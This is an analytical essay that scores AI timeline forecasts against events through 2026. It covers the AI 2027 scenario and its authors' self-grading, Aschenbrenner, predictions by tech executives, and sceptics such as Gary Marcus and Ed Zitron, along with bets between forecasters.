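Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected human-level AI in 2027. But a scenario is one detailed path, and its date can differ from the authors' median. It may be closer to the mode, which is the single most likely year. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median comes after its mode. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI):

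| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 50% |

She considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but she gives it a 16% chance, and her median is the end of 2029.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024 and had slipped to 2028 by publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept the date.

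The details of the story are even less likely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in it. The team also did not simply choose the most likely event for each month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%. Counting every wrong detail against the authors would be unfair, and the quantities they predicted for specific dates are a better test.

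Journalists also confused the measures. In early 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model, which ran by default on Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians prominently.

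### The authors' own grades

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. These are the main items:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
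| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising through 2025 | At year's end, about where the scenario began |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The 65% figure comes from averaging the pace ratios within each category and then combining the results. This method gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Without grouping by category, the mean of the 15 ratios is 75% and the median is 84%.

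The higher figures come from the seven quantities about computing power, which grew about as fast as predicted. If their ratios averaged 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The authors had good reason to prefer the lower figure, which made their predictions look worse. They had been unsure mainly about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, and they could check capability directly.

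The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. The authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5 points, and it was still only 80.9% in December. The starting figure, which matches o3's score from five attempts, may have misled them, as it did some respondents to the AI Digest survey.

The scenario's revenue forecast was much better than the survey's, which was too low by nearly half, but its authors wrote several months later and had newer sales figures. The scenario puts the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion and its valuation at $2.5 trillion in 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in revenue by July, so the larger of the two must have had at least $50 billion. In 2025, the leading company's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with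 about two months in the scenario.

The research speed-up matters most to the AI 2027 scenario, because everything after early 2027 depends on AI accelerating its own development. It's also the hardest quantity to measure. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Anthropic's technical staff, however, gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if they were right, research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments also need computing power. METR's trial came out after the scenario, and it led the forecasters to lower their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

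For METR's time horizon, a strict record should use the ratio of 0.66, which compares progress with the graph that readers saw, even though the graph contained an error. It can also include the ratio of 1.04, which compares progress with a typical path from the forecast's model. That path reaches tasks of about three working weeks, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

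The authors also judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. Assistants that order food or book trips struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents did well. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. Some descriptions, such as how a company trains a model to follow written rules, were already true when the story was published, and the authors called those predictions easy.

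In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the metrics and the type of average, and used 75% as its working figure. Part of the rise from 65% may have occurred because the update removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. Removing expired predictions is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a track record should keep them.

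The largest error in the August list concerned public attention to AI. The forecasters' chosen survey showed no increase, but they thought AI had plainly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked another measure.

They also acknowledged misses in the scenario's account of mid-2026. China's government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The scenario did better on Chinese models, which it placed about six months behind OpenBrain's. One index put the real gap at about four months, though the authors suspected this was too low.

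### Outside checks

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judges the scenario more generously than the scenario's own authors did. It puts progress in autumn 2025 about one month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August "essentially realized" by the end of September. Taking six months to reach what the scenario reached in five would mean progress at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace, compared with the authors' estimate of 0.65. The authors' stricter reading is better, because no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench by September or even by December. The writer acknowledges that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

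Readers also disputed the grades in comments on the authors' February review. One, who had made a separate assessment in November, would have said 75% to 80%. Another asked how the authors could measure the lead between companies without naming the leader. The same reader objected that they had never defined "frequently" in their prediction about how often companies would update their models. The reader had first taken it to mean retraining on new data every day or week, so the grade could depend on how the grader interpreted the word.

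Even a perfect score on the 2025 predictions would not settle the main dispute. Someone who expects slow change could accept nearly everything in the scenario up to the end of 2026 and still doubt that AI will then improve itself to superhuman levels within a year. The AI Futures Project expected that it would still be hard to tell at the end of 2026 whether this self-improvement would start in 2027.

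### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved

The AI Futures Project has collected both men's past medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure, for example, is based on the 30% chance he gave human-level AI by 2040. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April 2026.

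| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland was at first sceptical of short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety tend to hold them. He changed his mind after he and other forecasters badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved 29 years closer. Kokotajlo made his largest changes by 2020, and his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since then.

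Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo cited Lifland's work on the gaps between benchmark scores and real jobs. Lifland cited corrections to their model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had.

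Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons had been doubling faster than he and Lifland expected. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Lifland and colleagues reported medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's 80% range ended in April 2030, and Lifland's ended in October 2070.

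Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, though critics sometimes treat such revisions as a sign of unreliability. Revisions that always went the same way would be more worrying, because the next one would be predictable and the forecaster should already have made it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later for most of 2025 and then moved earlier in 2026, which doesn't show an obvious bias in either direction.

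In August, Kokotajlo grew somewhat more confident because three methods, using time horizons, revenue and the coding speed-up, gave him nearly the same date. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a late arrival wouldn't count against them if a government or company had deliberately slowed development.

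Less than three months later, new evidence from METR surprised the forecasters. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

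The research speed-up had been among the quantities furthest behind, but it was suddenly ahead. All the authors now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline, and he gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

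However, the five-month estimate is uncertain. One way to get 1.7 is to attribute 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2. The figure also comes from a single company.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt what people were inferring from them. He argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that the resulting systems will surpass experts in every other field. People with long timelines often expect the lack of data from those fields to hold AI back, which METR's report doesn't address. He also thinks additional computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

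In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing faster progress.

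### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but gave no probability. A two-year scorecard covering eight predictions marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open (including the AGI date) and two as too early to judge.

Three of the forecaster's predictions are on track: that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, that spending on AI infrastructure would soar, and that the inputs to AI would keep growing at a steady rate. Spending exceeded his projections. The assessment of the prediction about graduates relies on benchmarks, including a score of about 83% on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. That is good evidence about the benchmark's tasks but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

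Aschenbrenner expected computing power and better algorithms each to contribute half an order of magnitude a year to the growth of inputs, a factor of about 3.2 each and ten combined. Nathan Delisle checked this after one year and found it roughly supported, although individual models fell as much as half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. That scatter equals six months of the predicted combined growth, so one year's data couldn't have revealed a modest error in the rate.

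Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected open models to fade as American companies developed better algorithms and kept them secret, giving the United States a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, the best Chinese competitors, such as DeepSeek V4, were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. Kokotajlo and colleagues came much closer with their forecast of a six-month gap.

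One reader of the scorecard called this a miss but not a clear one, because the best models are still proprietary and investors evidently think their makers have a lasting advantage. The grader replied that a company can keep its lead without keeping the technology scarce. If a nearly equal model can be downloaded within months, secrecy only delays competitors. This seems right, and it matters because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI companies' secrets depended on secrecy doing more than that. The grader also promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, a condition that few graders state in advance.

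Graders disagree about his prediction of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index counted it as confirmed by including ordinary cloud services. The scorecard rated revenue as meaningfully behind his prediction, citing a March evaluation whose highest figure was about $60 billion. He was about right on the date if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic counts, but too early if he meant a single company.

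### Amodei, Musk and Altman

The heads of AI companies usually make predictions in interviews and blog posts, without probabilities. The AI Forecast Ledger marks three of the best known as missed, but they didn't fail equally badly:

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (March 2025) | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed; probably came late inside some AI companies |
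| Elon Musk, xAI (April 2024) | AI will be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Failed outright |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (January 2025) | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right for programming; failed for most other work |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was wrong. Inside AI companies, his claim seems to have come true later. In an April 2026 survey that Lifland and colleagues cite, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as fast at coding. The survey covered speed rather than the share of code written by AI, and it relied on employees' impressions, but they could hardly code that fast without leaving most of the writing to AI.

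Redwood Research gives Amodei and Anthropic some credit for their prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is still open, but wishes they had made more checkable predictions about the steps on the way. The 90% claim is one of the few they made, and it did not come true by its deadline.

Musk's claim had no agreed test, but it failed on any reasonable one. Almost a year after his date, even the AI 2027 team still thinks AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is yet to come. They give it about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, two years after Musk's date.

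Altman said that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025. The ledger's summary leaves out the word "may", although with it he couldn't strictly be wrong. But readers reasonably took the statement as a prediction. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon added that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels.

At least in software, agents did start doing paid work in 2025, the year Altman named. Claude Code came out that year, and according to the AI Futures Project, its annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. The writer Cal Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the predicted change didn't happen. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport accepts that agents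 were good at programming, but he credits this to "previous years", which leaves out Claude Code.

There is less evidence that AI agents materially changed companies' output in 2025. METR's trial found that early-2025 tools slowed developers down. In a later METR study, the tools made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Altman deserves partial credit for programming and none for the office work and errands that Weil described.

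All three men run companies that need enormous investment, which is easier to raise if investors believe powerful AI is close. That is a reason to discount their dates, though Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too early on the whole. The financial incentive doesn't prove they were insincere. The AI Futures Project reports that some researchers at AI companies predict the automation of AI research just as confidently in private as in public. Company leaders also see new models before outsiders do.

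Kokotajlo and colleagues had no AI product to sell, but they wanted the public to take the subject seriously. Three months after Altman's post, they predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that computer-using assistants would struggle to find users. Although they expected superhuman AI much sooner than most people did, they described that year's agents more accurately than the company selling them did.

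## Forecasters who expected slow progress

Gary Marcus correctly predicted that AI executives would miss several of their deadlines. At the end of 2025, he wrote that sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for the year had proved correct, but he did not name the one that failed. That is a 94% success rate, but almost nobody would have bet against many of these predictions.

### Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025

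Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In this table, a prediction is "disputed" if a well-known person had publicly suggested otherwise, and "vague" if it is hard to describe an outcome that would have made it false.

| High-confidence prediction | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Disputed | Right |
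| No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Disputed | Right |
| Agents are hyped but unreliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | Disputed | Mostly right |
| Profits from AI models stay modest or nonexistent | Undisputed | Right |
| AI safety institutes have little legal authority | Undisputed | Right |
| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper | Undisputed | Right |
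| AI replaces few if any radiologists | Undisputed | Right |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West | Undisputed | Mostly right; depends on how one counts Chinese services |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Undisputed | Right |
| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | Undisputed | Right |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Undisputed | Right |
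| Unreliability continues to "haunt" generative AI | Vague | Right |
| Hallucinations continue to haunt it | Vague | Right |
| Reasoning errors continue to haunt it | Vague | Right |
| OpenAI previews products long before they are solid and widely available | Vague | Probably right |
| The US regulates little, and much of the world looks to Europe | Vague | First half right |
| He stands by three predictions made an hour before the o3 announcement | Not scored | Belongs in the record for December 2024 |

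An item can count as "undisputed" even if someone disagreed. For example, one X user predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, includes that prediction and also grades two of the disputed items. It marks Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks as correct, because AI could perhaps pass a reading-comprehension task but not any four of the ten. It calls Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human "mostly false", and notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate.

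Marcus's prominent opponents on agents included Altman and Weil at OpenAI and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Newport recounts that Benioff had promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Marcus was right about errands and office work. But agents became useful to programmers, and programming isn't a "very narrow" use. It employed 1.9 million Americans in 2024, with salaries totaling around $250 billion a year, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*.

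### What sixteen out of seventeen is worth

Marcus reported one miss in seventeen "high confidence" predictions, which is roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect if "high confidence" meant about 95%. He deserves some credit for knowing how sure to be, but someone can be well calibrated on easy questions without knowing more than anyone else.

If Marcus gave each of the eight undisputed predictions 99% and a rival gave each 97%, getting all eight right would favour Marcus by a factor of only 1.18. The AGI prediction favours Marcus over Musk by a larger factor. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, he gave 40% to what happened, and Marcus's 99% is 2.5 times that.

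The same prediction gives Marcus almost no advantage over Ajeya Cotra. If she had given such AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, as she did for 2026, his advantage would be a factor of 1.04. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable. So Marcus's disputed predictions are evidence that he forecast 2025 better than Musk and Altman, but they barely distinguish him from the worried forecasters.

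The three disputed predictions are also closely related. A true AGI would have solved the ten tasks and worked as a reliable agent, so its arrival alone could have proved all three wrong.

Marcus also benefited from choosing to argue with people who made bold claims. Most of the predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI, probably because, as its introduction explains, people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. A sceptic who disputes the boldest claims will usually be right, even in a year when the typical forecaster is too cautious.

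### The medium- and low-confidence predictions

Marcus's other eight predictions did much worse than his headline figure suggests:

| Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains a lasting technical advantage; American and Chinese models converge, and some European ones catch up | Medium | Mostly right about America and China |
| Few companies adopt o3 at wide scale | Medium | Unclear; "wide scale" has no figure |
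| Companies remain tentative about using AI in real products | Medium | Disputed, like his 2024 prediction on adoption |
| 2025 "could well be" the year major AI companies' valuations start to fall | Medium | The leading company's valuation rose |
| OpenAI's video model Sora still has trouble with physics | Medium | Right, but one faulty clip is enough |
| Neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and older rule-based methods, becomes much more prominent | Medium | No measure |
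| "We may well see" a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | No threshold for "large" or "important" |
| There "could" be no "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap by general agreement | Low | Right |

Three of the eight predictions were right or mostly right, one got the direction of change wrong, and the other four can't be settled. Even Marcus, in his year-end review, said only that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise".

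Marcus's GPT-5 prediction may be the best on his list, although it was one of the two in which he had least confidence. Having learned from the argument over his 2024 list, he defined the GPT-5 level by abilities instead of by name. OpenAI released a model named GPT-5 in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) counted the disappointment with it among the warning signs of an AI bubble. Marcus wrote that models might instead become very good at tasks for which developers can make high-quality synthetic training data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. This fairly describes a year in which AI improved greatly at mathematics and programming while agents struggled to book hotels.

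In his predictions for 2026, Marcus said there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Within a year, the AI Futures Project was giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. His prediction about 2027 is therefore much bolder than he expected, and he will deserve real credit if it proves correct.

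Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence. According to The Argument, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion, which suggests that investors were still confident. But he had also said that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no rise can prove him wrong. He expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025, because he thought researchers had become more open to new ideas.

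### The bet with Brundage

Marcus is unusual among AI commentators in offering bets on his views. In 2022 he challenged Musk to bet on human-level AI, and other experts helped raise the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't respond, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022). Marcus says Musk also ignored two later offers of a million dollars, which Marcus made in reply to the forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026.

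Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
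- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language or by working with a non-expert.
- **The most capable people:** write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides the outcome, and may count a task that no system has attempted if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Exactly the same system doesn't have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify.

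At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of eight successes is above 91%, so even someone who thought AI had a 90% chance would do better on Marcus's side. A win for Marcus would therefore count against Brundage's confidence without showing that AI had progressed slowly. Brundage and Marcus added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's own beliefs from the odds.

In the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. Marcus staked ten cents for each dollar Brundage staked, but on that estimate a fair bet would have required him to stake almost $5.

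The bet between Marcus and Brundage was still open in early December 2026. In September, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". But the judges must decide what AI could do within the cost limits, so a task can count before anyone has demonstrated it. Even if AI manages the six easier tasks, Brundage needs at least two of the four hardest. Translating proofs looks like one of the more promising of these, especially since the two men made it easier. AI would now have to translate 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, or on mathematics that takes only a little reading beyond them.

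AI's recent mathematical results may also help Brundage with the discovery task. The terms let the judges decide whether solving a Millennium Prize Problem counts as a Nobel-quality discovery. They could object that mathematics isn't science and that solving a known problem doesn't shift a paradigm.

### Schmidt, Marcus and "pure fantasy"

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in AI mathematics. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw the progress coming, and says Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd links the phrase to a later post by another X user rather than to Marcus's own, so it is unclear exactly what claim Marcus was rejecting. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a Schmidt forecast from that year, probably the same one, that we would likely see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based".

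That wording set a deadline of July 2026. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by mid-August, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. Schmidt may have been a couple of months early on a strict reading, and he never defined "world-class". But someone who calls a prediction a pure fantasy doesn't expect it to come true two months late.

If "likely" meant at least 55% and "pure fantasy" at most 5%, Schmidt's forecast gave the result at least 11 times the probability that Marcus's did. That factor is far more than Marcus could gain from all eight undisputed predictions about 2025. Marcus made this mistake in passing in the middle of the year, so a list of year-end predictions can easily leave it out.

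Many others underestimated progress as Marcus did, including most of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. Some people overestimated it. Aidan McLau, for example, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but an AI solved one about nine months after the deadline.

Schmidt isn't a reliable forecaster in general, either. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which didn't happen (Straight Arrow News, *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*). In December he repeated the mathematics forecast more cautiously, telling an audience that "many people believe" there would be AI mathematicians in the next year (The Harvard Crimson, 2025).

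When OpenAI released its large collection of results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had revealed almost nothing about its method or failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might depend on synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, and have no use outside mathematics. It is reasonable to ask what the results imply for other fields, but this doesn't justify his earlier verdict on Schmidt's forecast, because that forecast was about mathematics.

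### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, a technology columnist whose newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, makes much stronger predictions than Marcus, who makes many cautious ones. Zitron has argued since 2024 that AI is a financial bubble and that the technology is near its limits. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in 2026 after seeing a Reddit post that mocked it.

Luu worried that the Reddit user had picked the worst predictions, so he asked ChatGPT to list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the original posts and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were bound to come true. For example, he didn't score the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which he considered almost a tautology because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or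 the other. The Reddit user had counted it as a miss because OpenAI hadn't collapsed, even though it had raised the money.

Luu concluded that Zitron was wrong on nearly every prediction that had come due. His clearest miss was rejecting Google's forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron said the number was so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it. By November, Google was reporting more than 650 million monthly users, and Luu gives a figure of 750 million for the end of the year.

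Luu also examined a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. These are the companies' results in billions of dollars, with Alphabet standing for Google:

| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 165 | 201 | 83 | 30% |
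| Alphabet | 350 | 403 | 129 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 262 | 305 | 143 | 18% |

Zitron gave no date for Meta's death, so a strict grader would leave that claim unscored, and Luu concedes that someone could say Meta hasn't died yet. Zitron's claim about growth was false, because all three companies were already growing by at least 12% a year when he made it, and they have all grown faster since.

Some of Zitron's errors came from his data. He based his claim that Facebook was declining on an outside estimate that contradicted most others. He also calculated that Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was only $3.6 billion and hinted that the company's own figures were suspicious. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind this calculation and found that it counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Once these errors were corrected, the figures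 were consistent.

Luu thinks his review almost certainly contains several errors. He finds it hard to stay careful while reading a long run of bad arguments, and says a team of independent raters would do the job better. After publication, a reader persuaded him that one prediction he had scored was about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. He guesses that most of Zitron's factual claims are wrong, but he didn't sample them at random. He also treats some of Zitron's insults as forecasts made with at least 99.9999% confidence. That is too literal, though Zitron could hardly have meant anything below 90%.

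The Argument reached a similar verdict by comparing Zitron's articles from 2024 with those from 2026. In 2024 he wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and that it wasn't becoming much more efficient. By 2026, GPT-4-level performance cost about a thousandth of what it did when OpenAI released GPT-4. The magazine considers his early case plausible, because few companies were using AI and the technology needed to improve a great deal. When it improved, he kept his conclusion but changed his argument to allegations of fraud.

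Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* describes the closest thing to a reply from Zitron. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years and estimated that language models were "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, but nobody can check how much of that he would exclude as financialization. He had earlier written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found few testable predictions after November 2025.

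### Sceptics who gave dates and thresholds

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many give a year before which something won't happen. Such a prediction fails if the event happens before that year, so Brooks can't quietly move the date, but it succeeds by default if nothing happens. Gary Marcus cited Brooks in support of his own predictions about robots and driverless cars. When Marcus asked him about humanoid robots in 2026, Brooks said that none in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

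In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) used revenue thresholds to settle a disagreement about the bubble. The thresholds included annual revenue below $400 million for Anthropic in 2025 or 2026, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gave him about 4%. Anthropic's revenue was far above the threshold. Even Zitron's mistaken figure for 2025 was nine times as high, and by September 2026 the company was earning $400 million in less than three days. If the year ends without a crash, the likelihood ratio will be 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3, in Marcus's favour. Remmelt's forecast was wrong in direction, but it will lower his score only slightly because he gave a crash a modest probability.

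Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of several milestones would be reached by 1 January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a training run on hardware worth a billion dollars. Traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chances of winning at 8%.

By 2025 both men were making quite different forecasts. Besiroglu had bet that within five years AI would produce number-theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Barnett expected the *AI 2027* scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029, but he didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. Forecasts that combine fast technical progress with a much slower effect on the economy have done well so far.

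The best-known sceptical timelines have hardly begun to resolve. Erdil's 30% chance of fully automated remote work within ten years comes to about 3.5% a year if spread evenly, so its absence so far is almost no evidence for or against his forecast. He also assumed that Nvidia's revenue growth would slow, but the AI companies' own sales more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026 and show no sign of slowing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, a forecast that events could refute soon but can't confirm for a long time. LeCun still gives no date.

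Taylor G. Lunt predicted that AI wouldn't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. He also rejected the prediction in *AI 2027* that games of 2025 quality would take only a month to make by July 2027. People will disagree about what counts as "substantially", but the claim about games should be fairly easy to check.

### Slow adoption, late arrivals and supposed limits

Sceptics' most accurate predictions were about AI's reliability and how quickly it would change ordinary work. AI agents remained unreliable at most office tasks in 2025, and Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. In September, Marcus cited new San Francisco Fed estimates of US productivity, which Bloomberg described as "not pretty". But Todd and most other forecasters had also expected little change in the economy by now. The evidence therefore counts against a few executives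 and enthusiasts, but hardly at all against people who expect large effects later.

Sceptics were also right that executives' dates would slip. Todd estimates that when company leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That supports discounting their dates, but not the stronger claim that the promised abilities won't arrive. Marcus made the stronger claim about agents when he told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver on the promises, because companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". His claim has no deadline, so it can't yet be scored as wrong, but agents improved a great deal in the following year.

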